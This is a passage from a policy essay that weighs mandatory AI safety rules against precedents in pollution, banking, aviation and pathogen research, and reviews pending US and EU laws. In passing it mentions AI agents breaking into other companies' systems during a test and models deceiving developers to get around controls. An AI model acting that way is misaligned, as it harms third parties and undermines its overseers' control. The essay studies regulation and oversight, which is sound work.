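Soot contains fine particles, known as PM2.5, that contribute to heart and lung diseases. Because these diseases also have other causes, nobody can name a person killed by a particular power station's soot. Researchers instead estimate the deaths by comparing places and periods with cleaner and dirtier air. The law can still regulate soot because an inspector can measure what leaves the chimney without knowing who breathes it in.

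A regulator can use a standard or a tax to cut pollution. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of soot, and removing a tonne costs the first factory $20 and the second $80. A standard that makes each remove 50 tonnes costs them $5,000 in total. With a tax of $50 a tonne, the first factory removes all 100 tonnes, for $2,000, and the second removes nothing and pays $5,000 to the government. Pollution halves either way, but cleaning costs $3,000 less under the tax.

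Ideally, the tax would equal the damage done by one more tonne of pollution, but *The use of standards and prices for environment protection* (Baumol and Oates, 1971) pointed out that this is usually hard to estimate. A government can also fix the total amount of pollution and let companies trade permits. *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2022) found that such schemes had cut American pollution more, and at lower cost, than conventional mandates. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) attributes much of the saving from trading sulphur dioxide permits to a fortunate coincidence, the earlier deregulation of railways.

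The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 how to choose between a tax and a limit on pollution when costs are uncertain. A limit is better if damage rises steeply with each extra tonne, because a tax set slightly too low could allow a disaster. If damage rises gently but cutting pollution might be very expensive, a tax is better. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, found that limits can also be better than taxes when nobody can justify particular probabilities.

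Weitzman's reasoning favours firm limits on AI dangers that could suddenly become catastrophic. Tradable permits would work badly against misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a weapon will go to whichever developer has bought the right to skip its safeguards. With soot, by contrast, it may not matter which factory removes a tonne.

### What clean-air rules cost and saved

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected in *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020* that the 1990 amendments to the act would prevent more than 230,000 early deaths in 2020 alone. It estimated that year's benefits at almost $2 trillion and direct costs at $65 billion, a ratio of about 30 to one. Its low estimate was about three to one and its high estimate 90 to one. About 85 per cent of the benefits come from fewer deaths due to particle pollution, so the result depends mainly on how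 many people the particles kill and the dollar value assigned to each life saved.

Aldy and colleagues report that critics have faulted several of the agency's overall studies for crediting the Act with every improvement in air quality since 1970, although some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Adding all the rules together can also hide a wasteful one. Aldy and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably compare the Act's total benefits with its total costs. But even if the amendments caused only a tenth of the benefits in the agency's central estimate, those benefits would still be worth about three times the costs.

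In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone, while continuing to estimate the cost to industry. According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), the agency justified the change by saying that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It says it still considers health and will resume the calculations when it has better models.

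Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the agency had published ranges and tested its assumptions for decades. They add that costs are also uncertain, yet the agency's new analysis of a rule on gas turbines has only six lines on that uncertainty. Hubbell led the team that built the EPA's software for estimating these benefits, so he is defending his own work, but the objection about costs is a good one. Jeff Holmstead, a senior air official under George W. Bush, told Axios that the estimates had mostly helped win support for rules and that dropping them would probably not change any decisions.

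An AI regulator would have much weaker data than the EPA, because a developer's accounts show what a safeguard costs but there is no record of the break-ins it prevents. If the regulator counted only the effects it could price with confidence, it would find almost every AI safeguard too expensive.

### Banks and the same safe assets

A factory pollutes every day, but a bank may harm nobody for decades before it fails. When it does, people who had no dealings with it can lose their jobs, which is why Haldane (2010), then a senior official at the Bank of England, compared the danger to exhaust fumes in *The $100 billion question*.

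Capital rules are meant to reduce this danger in advance. Suppose a bank lends $100 billion, of which $92 billion comes from depositors and other lenders and $8 billion, the bank's capital, comes from its owners. If borrowers fail to repay $5 billion, the owners bear the whole loss. If the bank had only $3 billion of capital, the same loss would leave it unable to repay everyone, and other banks that had lent to it might fail as well. More capital also gives the owners more to lose from reckless lending.

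Charging banks after a crisis would not work, because they could not pay for all the damage. Haldane put the direct cost of the American bailout at about $100 billion, which banks could have repaid over time. But world output in 2009 was about $4 trillion lower than it would have been without the crisis, and he estimated the long-term loss at between $60 trillion and $200 trillion. Recovering that loss would take a levy of more than $1.5 trillion a year, when the largest global banks were together worth only about $1.2 trillion. Making rivals share the cost, as Friedman proposes for AI developers, would have covered only a small part of the loss.

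The capital rules did not prevent the crisis of 2008, partly because they encouraged many banks to make the same mistake. The rules required less capital for assets classed as safer. An American bank generally needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to companies, $4 for $100 of ordinary home loans, and only $1.60 for $100 of top-rated securities built from such loans. Many banks therefore bought these securities. When house prices fell, these banks lost money at the same time, and each bank that sold its securities pushed down the value of everyone else's. Lehman Brothers reported a capital ratio of about 11 per cent, well above the minimum, a few days before it went bankrupt.

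A compulsory AI test could also give every developer the same blind spot, but this is not always worse than letting them choose their own tests. Suppose ten models share a dangerous flaw, and any test has a 5 per cent chance of missing it. With ten independent tests, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one developer misses the flaw but almost no chance that all ten do. With one shared test, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten miss it; otherwise, none do.

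A banking system can usually survive one failure but not ten at once, so it benefits from variety. If a single dangerous AI release could cause a catastrophe, the shared test would be safer. The warning from 2008 applies better to AI systems that are dangerous when they fail together, as they might if most hospitals in a country relied on models with the same weakness.

Haldane also described how limits on American banks disappeared. Laws from 1927 and 1933 restricted where banks could open branches and kept ordinary banking apart from most trading in securities. Congress had largely removed these limits by 1999, after banks complained that the limits were costly and inefficient. Between 1990 and 2007 the three largest banks' share of the industry's assets rose from 10 to 40 per cent. A mandate against a rare disaster is likely to lose support in the long periods between disasters, when it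 seems to achieve nothing.

### Aviation

Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The death rate per boarding fell by about 97 per cent.

A new type of airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator certifies it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe DO-178C, an aviation software standard that requires developers to document their work so that auditors can trace it from start to finish. They argue that such rules helped innovation by making liability more predictable, but their brief account of aviation includes no measurements to support this.

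It is hard to say how much of the fall in deaths is due to mandates, because engines, weather forecasts and pilot training improved over the same period. Some rules clearly addressed a known cause of death. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Voluntary work also mattered. In 1998 American airlines, manufacturers and the FAA began studying accidents together and agreeing on remedies, many of which airlines adopted without being ordered to. Over the next ten years the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent. But the FAA could have imposed the remedies, so this does not show what airlines would have done without a regulator.

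The 1974 crash also changed how the industry learns from near misses. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly.

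Certification can also fail. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An AI regulator that relied on developers to test their own models would run the same risk.

Airlines have commercial reasons to be careful that AI developers partly lack. A crash kills an airline's own customers and crew and also frightens passengers away from other airlines, so the whole industry wants to prevent crashes. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer may not inconvenience any of its developer's customers. Mandates are therefore more necessary for AI than for aviation, but AI developers have less reason than airlines to help make them work.

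Aviation's technical methods do not transfer easily to AI either. An engineer can trace a line of flight software to the requirement it is supposed to meet, but nobody can do this for the billions of numbers in an AI model. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades and build up a record over millions of flights, whereas AI developers replace their best models every few months.

### When safety depends on someone else's precautions

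An airline that searches all its own passengers' bags may still load a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed this kind of danger in *Interdependent Security* (2003). In one of their examples, a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland in 1988. Investigators concluded that the suitcase had started its journey in Malta on a different airline.

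Computer networks work in a similar way. Suppose two companies share a network. Precautions cost each company $18 million, and a break-in would cost it $100 million, which it can lose only once. Without precautions, a company has a 20 per cent chance of a direct break-in. If its neighbour takes no precautions, it also has an independent 25 per cent chance of a break-in through the neighbour, which its own precautions cannot stop.

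Precautions cost each company $18 million. If the neighbour takes precautions, a company's own precautions save it an expected $20 million, so it buys them. If the neighbour is careless, they save only $15 million, because the neighbour could still cause the company to lose the $100 million, so it doesn't buy them. Both companies can therefore stay careless, each expecting to lose $40 million, although both would be safe if each spent $18 million.

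A law that bound only one of the two companies would protect both, because the other would then find precautions worth buying. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping. But if precautions cost $25 million, the second company would not follow the first, so the law would have to bind both. Both would still be better off than when neither took precautions.

Tipping could help when AI developers share suppliers or software and can infect one another. It is less likely to protect outsiders, because the model includes only the companies' own losses.

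### Research on dangerous viruses

In 2012 scientists published experiments that had produced strains of H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals. Supporters thought the work would help them prepare for a pandemic, while critics feared that an accident or a terrorist could start one. In 2014 the US government paused funding for such experiments and commissioned a study of their risks and benefits. The study estimated the risk of accidents but could not quantify the benefits, so it described them qualitatively.

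*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposes to get round this by pricing the risk and adding it to the cost of the research. Suppose an experiment would cost $2 million and has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $100 million. The grant committee would then treat the experiment as costing $102 million and fund it only if the science seemed worth that much. If a safer method cut the chance to one in 100 million, the added cost would fall to $1 million, so scientists would have a strong reason to look for safer methods.

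They suggested two ways of setting the price. Laboratories could be strictly liable for accidents and have to buy insurance, or a public body could estimate the risk and charge for it. An insurer loses money if it sets the price too low, so it has a reason to be accurate, whereas a public body may give in to political pressure. But no insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so the law would have to cap the liability. If the cap in the example were $10 billion, an accurate premium would be about $10,000, excluding the insurer's overheads. The laboratory would then pay for only a ten-thousandth of the expected harm, while a public charge can cover all of it.

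A charge paid beforehand can also cover deliberate misuse. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, point out that a victim may never be able to prove that terrorists learned from a particular scientific paper. The charge doesn't require that proof. They also worry that laboratories would hide accidents if reporting them raised their costs, so they suggest forbidding insurers to increase premiums after an accident is reported. Research might also move to countries without a charge, though they expect many scientists to prefer to stay at leading laboratories.

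In *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Roger Pielke later supported a stricter version, which would allow risky pandemic research only if private insurers will cover it. If none would, the rule would amount to a ban.

As with this research, a few organisations developing frontier AI may impose a tiny chance of an enormous loss, and there is no agreed past disaster from which to calculate that chance. But the risk of a laboratory accident is easier to estimate, because analysts have records of smaller accidents and models of how diseases spread. If experts' estimates of an AI danger differed a hundredfold, the charge could be $1 million or $100 million. A grant committee is also supposed to consider the public benefit of the research, while a developer would compare the charge with its own revenue. It might readily pay $100 million and deploy the model, which would be acceptable only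 if the estimate was right.

### How well each field fits AI

The table divides AI into two cases because the answers differ so much.

| Field | Can anyone measure the harm beforehand? | Is there a tested safeguard? | Can investigators find the source? | Who must comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | Yes, statistically | Yes | Usually, by measuring emissions | Thousands of plants and millions of vehicles |
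| Banking | Partly | Partly; capital is weak against shared losses | Yes | Mainly large, connected banks |
| Aviation | Yes, from accidents and near misses | Yes | Usually | Every manufacturer and airline |
| Pathogen research | Only roughly | Yes, for containment | Often for accidents, rarely for misuse | A few laboratories |
| AI agents breaking into systems | Partly, from tests and incidents | Partly; isolation works if done properly | Yes, if developers keep records | Each company running capable agents |
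| An AI-assisted epidemic | No | Refusals, which attackers may get around | Rarely | Everyone offering an equally capable model |

The comparisons mostly support mandatory safety measures to stop AI agents from breaking into other people's computers. A developer can isolate an agent before it reaches those computers, and a regulator can count escapes without waiting for a victim to complain, just as a pollution inspector can measure soot. Aviation shows that companies can learn a lot from one another's near misses if those are reported to them.

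The comparison with pathogen research supports special precautions against an AI-assisted epidemic as long as only a few developers have models that could help cause one. The comparison is much weaker once anyone can download such a model, because nobody can then lock it up like a virus sample. No AI safeguard is as well tested as an aircraft part or a chimney filter, which is a reason against any rule that prescribes one particular method.

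These four fields may make mandates look better than they are, because all of them already had safety rules and nobody can observe the same industries without any. Ordinary software suggests a different conclusion. For decades companies released programs with faults and fixed them later, mostly without a regulator's approval, and the public gained a great deal. This worked fairly well because most faults did limited damage and companies could replace the faulty programs. Software is a good precedent for AI systems that share those two features, but a poor one for a model that could help start an epidemic.

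## Whom to bind and what to require

Several parties may be able to prevent the harm an AI system does, whereas a software company can usually repair its own faulty program. A developer trains the model, another business may build a product on it, a user gives it instructions, and potential victims can sometimes protect themselves. A law could bind any of them, and it could require anything from publishing a report to stopping completely.

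### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the total cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this is to make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a given harm at the lowest cost, pay for that harm.

Suppose 1,000 businesses use an AI agent that sometimes sends private files to strangers. Each business could stop the leaks with a $20,000 filter, for a total of $20 million. The developer could correct the model once for $5 million, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. But if the leaks happen at only one business, because it gave the agent access to files the agent did not need, that business can remove the access for almost nothing.

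Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in 1972 by asking who was best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. A user could catch an AI system's mistakes by checking every answer, but rarely knows which answers need checking.

Someone who misuses a model could prevent the harm simply by not misusing it. Since some people ignore the law, the state also has to look for whoever could prevent the harm most easily among those who would obey it. For fraud, this may be a bank that can hold a suspicious payment. Potential victims of an epidemic can do very little, and a business that sells a chatbot may not recognise a dangerous question about viruses, so the developer is better placed to make the model refuse. Companies that make DNA to order could also check for dangerous sequences, which would help whichever model the attacker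 had used.

When an AI system acts in ways no one intended, whom to bind depends largely on who is running it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, only OpenAI could have contained them with little effort. If a hospital runs an agent, the hospital chooses what the agent may do, while the developer determines how reliably the agent follows instructions. In *United States*, the lawyer Tam suggests that businesses restrict their AI systems' permissions and set up ways to switch off autonomous functions.

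When harm comes from many uses combined, there may be no one who can easily prevent it. One developer cannot clean up ten thousand websites of unchecked health advice, although a search engine could show fewer of them. Developers can at least mark what their systems produce, and California already has a watermarking law, SB 942. Readers can learn from a mark that a machine wrote the advice, but not whether the advice is wrong.

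### A rule for one company or for two

Jensen Huang wants lawmakers to regulate AI products, which would leave the general-purpose models behind them alone. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how this could make products less safe. In their model, a general developer builds a system and a specialist adapts it, for example for hospitals. The game has four steps:

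1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer brings the system to a safety level g.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level s, and the companies collect the revenue.

In the simplest version, each unit of final safety brings in revenue r. The developer receives a share δ (delta) of it, and c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each company:

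developer's profit = δ × r × s − c₀ × g²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × s − c₁ × (s − g)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. For example, suppose r is 4, both costs are 1, and the companies always divide the revenue equally.

| Rule | Developer's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
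| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The rule in the second row requires less safety than the companies would have provided without it, yet it lowers safety from 2 to 1.6. The developer knows the specialist must reach 1.6 by law, so it stops spending on safety. Its revenue falls by 0.8, but it saves 1 in costs. A stricter rule on the specialist alone, such as a minimum of 2.2, would raise safety but leave the specialist with almost no profit.

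Rules that bind both companies work better because each company's safety work also earns money for the other. Without a rule, each considers only its own half of the revenue and so does too little safety work. When the law requires both to do more, each gains from the other's extra work, and both end up richer.

This result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. That is plausible for a hospital buying a system to read X-rays, since the hospital suffers if the system makes mistakes. It is much less plausible for safeguards against biological weapons, which mostly protect people who are not customers. If safety brought in no revenue, neither company would do safety work without a rule. In that case, a weak rule on the specialist could not make things worse, and rules on both companies would raise safety but reduce profits.

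However, developers do some safety work to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits, and they might do less of it if the law made other businesses responsible. Sharing the work can also be cheaper. In the example, reaching a safety level of 2 costs 4 if one company does everything but 2 in total if two companies each do half.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. Nearly everything the developer can do to protect outsiders has to happen before release.

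Suppose a flaw in a model does $10 million of harm a month. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, and the developer finds the flaw after two months and switches the model off, the harm stops at $20 million. If the model is open, the developer can't switch off downloaded copies, and if people keep using them for five years, the harm reaches $600 million. Finding the flaw before release therefore prevents 30 times as much harm for the open model, so the law can reasonably require more testing of it.

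Some proposals fit open models badly. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train. If an operator offers the system to others, the bill would apply only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that gives its model away might never earn that much, so the bill could leave out the models that are hardest to recall.

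The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill, counts publishing an open model as deployment. It leaves out internal use, because it limits the term to access outside the developer's custody. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose what it calls systemic risk.

Restricting an open release also achieves little if people can already download something equally dangerous. A regulator should therefore measure how much danger the new model adds to what is already available. This will sometimes mean allowing a release that would have been unacceptable a year earlier.

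### Regulating the company

A law aimed at developers has to define which developers it covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or basic calculations. As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed a fixed threshold like this. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million today and the cost halved every two years, they would cost $12.5 million after six years, and the law would cover companies far from the frontier. Legislators amended the bill to exclude models that cost less than $100 million to train.

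Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers as companies. A developer might come under the law once its yearly spending on AI research or computing reached a certain amount. They give three main reasons:

- A system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, so the amount of training is a poor guide to danger.
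- Some dangers come from how a company operates. An employee might sabotage a safety system, for example, or a rival might steal research secrets.
- Rules on every use of AI would burden the many businesses that adopt it, whereas only five to ten American companies build frontier systems.

American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level because their risky products change quickly. This approach also suits internal deployment, since the law covers a developer before it releases anything.

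The weakness of regulating only large companies is that small ones can also be dangerous. If a model that cost $100 million to train can help someone start an epidemic, so can an equally capable model that later costs $12.5 million. Regulating large companies works best when the danger comes from the newest systems, whose abilities nobody knows yet. Once a specific ability is known to be dangerous, the law has to cover everyone who offers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses still have some role.

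Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a much stricter form of company regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and all AI companies would have to renew their charters every ten years and put a union representative on the board. There may be good reasons for the board requirement, but they have little to do with protecting strangers from an unsafe system, so the arguments for safety mandates do not support it.

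### What the law requires now

After the fight over SB 1047, state legislators shifted from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The table shows the main American state laws and the duties the EU imposes for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Law | When it applies | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers using more than 10²⁶ training operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days |
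| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with the same computing and revenue thresholds | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Frontier developers | Have an independent auditor check compliance every year |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Generally, models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the company's revenue | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |

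None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, but the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw one. California could fine a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue up to $1 million for a violation, or about 13 minutes of its revenue. The EU could fine the same developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or $1.2 billion.

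California's and New York's laws can miss two kinds of danger to outsiders. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with a draft bill that members of Congress published in June. Under the state laws, a catastrophic risk has to involve a single incident. A model that contributed to 300 separate deaths over a year might therefore not count, even though the harm would far exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The states also define most reportable incidents by actual harm, such as injury or lost property, so a developer may not have to report a near miss. The June draft removed both conditions, but it also left out a type of incident that the state laws cover, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

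### The proposals in Congress

Three broader federal bills were under discussion in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

**The SAFE AI Act** is a bipartisan discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Developers may release several generations of models in that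 time.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a licence before any advanced model is released. Independent organisations would test the models. In September, Schiff had argued for monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

**The FRONTIER Act** would demand the least of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version in July, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers would publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept independent audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that companies that only use other people's AI tools would have the lightest duties. The July version would have barred some state rules, but Broadband Breakfast's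 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Trahan's November revision would let stronger state rules stand. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revised bill.

Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

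None of these proposals is law, and all face a president who says existing powers are sufficient. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for frontier safety rules but says it is uncertain what can pass under divided government.

A safety law's coverage matters as much as its strictness. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and its reporting duty excludes incidents during structured testing. But the attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied. The SAFE AI Act comes much closer to addressing the problem because it provides for testing of internal deployments.

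### Reports, tests and audits

A measure is proportionate if it reduces the danger enough to justify its burden and if no milder measure would work as well. Someone has to make that judgement, and the company needs a way to challenge it.

Publishing a safety framework places little burden on a large developer and lets outsiders check whether the developer follows it. Under their voluntary commitments to the White House, companies disclosed only about half of what scorers looked for, which weakens the case for the milder option of leaving publication up to them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in favour of requiring these frameworks. A limitation of this requirement is that a company can publish a weak plan and follow it faithfully.

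Incident reports protect people more directly. The agency running Australia's Medicare portal could not repair a weakness it did not know about, and under voluntary reporting it was not told for at least 29 days. A duty to warn a known victim within days is therefore easy to justify, but a duty to tell a regulator about every minor failure is harder to justify because someone has to read the reports. If a regulator received 30,000 a year and spent an hour on each, it would need about 15 full-time officials to read them. Monthly summaries of the minor failures would be enough.

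More of the arguments for compulsion support the duties to disclose dangers and report accidents than support any other requirement. Outsiders have a moral claim to know about dangers they never accepted, and fairness requires developers who learn from others' accidents to report their own. Both reasons hold even if catastrophe is unlikely. But they do not justify requiring a licence, because a company can share what it knows and still decide for itself whether to deploy.

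Requiring tests needs somewhat more evidence to justify it, since testing costs money and can itself endanger people. The economic argument supports a testing requirement when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. The mildest version has developers run their own tests, but a developer has an interest in passing them, so there is a good case for having someone else check.

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own plan or whether its system is safe. Illinois requires the first kind of audit, which a company with a weak plan could pass. A coalition of campaign groups therefore asked the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards.

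Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But an evaluator that earns $10 million a year from a developer will want the contract renewed, even if this year's fee is guaranteed. The regulator could avoid this problem by choosing the evaluator and billing the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

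### Safety standards

A standard goes further than an audit because it specifies how safe a company's system must be. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act required developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that this requirement was unworkable if read narrowly and would not produce a proportionate burden.

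In the earlier example of three safeguards against a $20 billion loss, society did best with the $40 million one. A developer required to reduce the risk as far as possible would have to buy the $160 million one, which would leave society worse off than with no safeguard.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred amendments from the European Parliament that used a standard of reasonableness, as negligence law does. A court or regulator would compare the burden of a precaution with the likelihood and severity of the harm. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and people affected by AI to have a say in which risks were acceptable. The final Act requires developers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", still without reference to cost. But it allows them to leave a remaining risk if it is acceptable.

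Companies may not know what a reasonableness standard requires. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable. A regulator could publish examples, such as isolating agents from the internet during hacking tests, and let companies use other methods that they showed worked equally well. The collective-action argument supports a common minimum of this kind, because careful developers would no longer lose customers to rivals that skipped such precautions.

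### Licences and limits on pace

Licensing puts the burden of delay on the developer, since even a safe model may sit unused while officials examine it. If a regulator relies on audits instead, a dangerous model may be in use before anyone objects. Licensing is therefore easiest to justify when a mistaken release would be catastrophic and irreversible, as with open weights that could help someone make a biological weapon. For most other models, testing with a power to intervene would be less restrictive and probably sufficient. A licence that covered only release would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026.

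The regulator must also have the capacity to test models. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a pre-release test is only as effective as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing agency, allows. If an overworked agency missed its deadline, automatic approval would let dangerous models through, while automatic refusal would block useful ones for no reason. Congress would have to fund enough testers before licensing could work under either rule.

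The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities, or the resources used to build them, and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The main argument for such limits is the collective-action argument, since a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. But that argument supports limits only if faster development is more dangerous. Foreign competition also weakens the case for long delays. Requiring a person to approve important steps in the research would be milder than a fixed wait and might remove much of the danger.

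Amodei wants companies to wait before using powerful new models to build their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him as saying that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but that a full stop would be infeasible and undesirable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Supporters of a permanent ban have to show that no safeguard would ever be good enough, which is much harder than showing that current safeguards are inadequate.

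### Halt orders

Once a serious danger has appeared, the power to stop a model is the hardest power to replace with a milder one. A fine alone may not make a developer comply. The Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A developer earning $40 billion a year could pay that and keep defying the order, so courts would also need the power to enforce the order itself.

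Anthropic's draft limits this power to imminent dangers. That makes sense for a model running on the developer's own computers, because officials can wait for clear evidence and still have the model switched off. The limit works badly for open releases. An attacker might need two years to make a weapon with a downloaded model, so the danger would not be imminent on the day of release, even though no one could prevent it after that day. The law should therefore require less evidence to briefly delay an irreversible release than to shut down an existing service.

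The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Letting an official act first in an emergency makes sense, because a court case could take months. But Anthropic's experience in June, when it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, shows why the official should have to give reasons. A judge could then review the order within days and end it unless the government produced evidence.

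The people a model endangers have as much interest as the company does in whether an official stops it. The company can go to court if an official wrongly stops its model, but outsiders may never learn that an official wrongly let one continue. Publishing the reasons for both kinds of decision, without details that would help an attacker, would give outsiders some chance to object.
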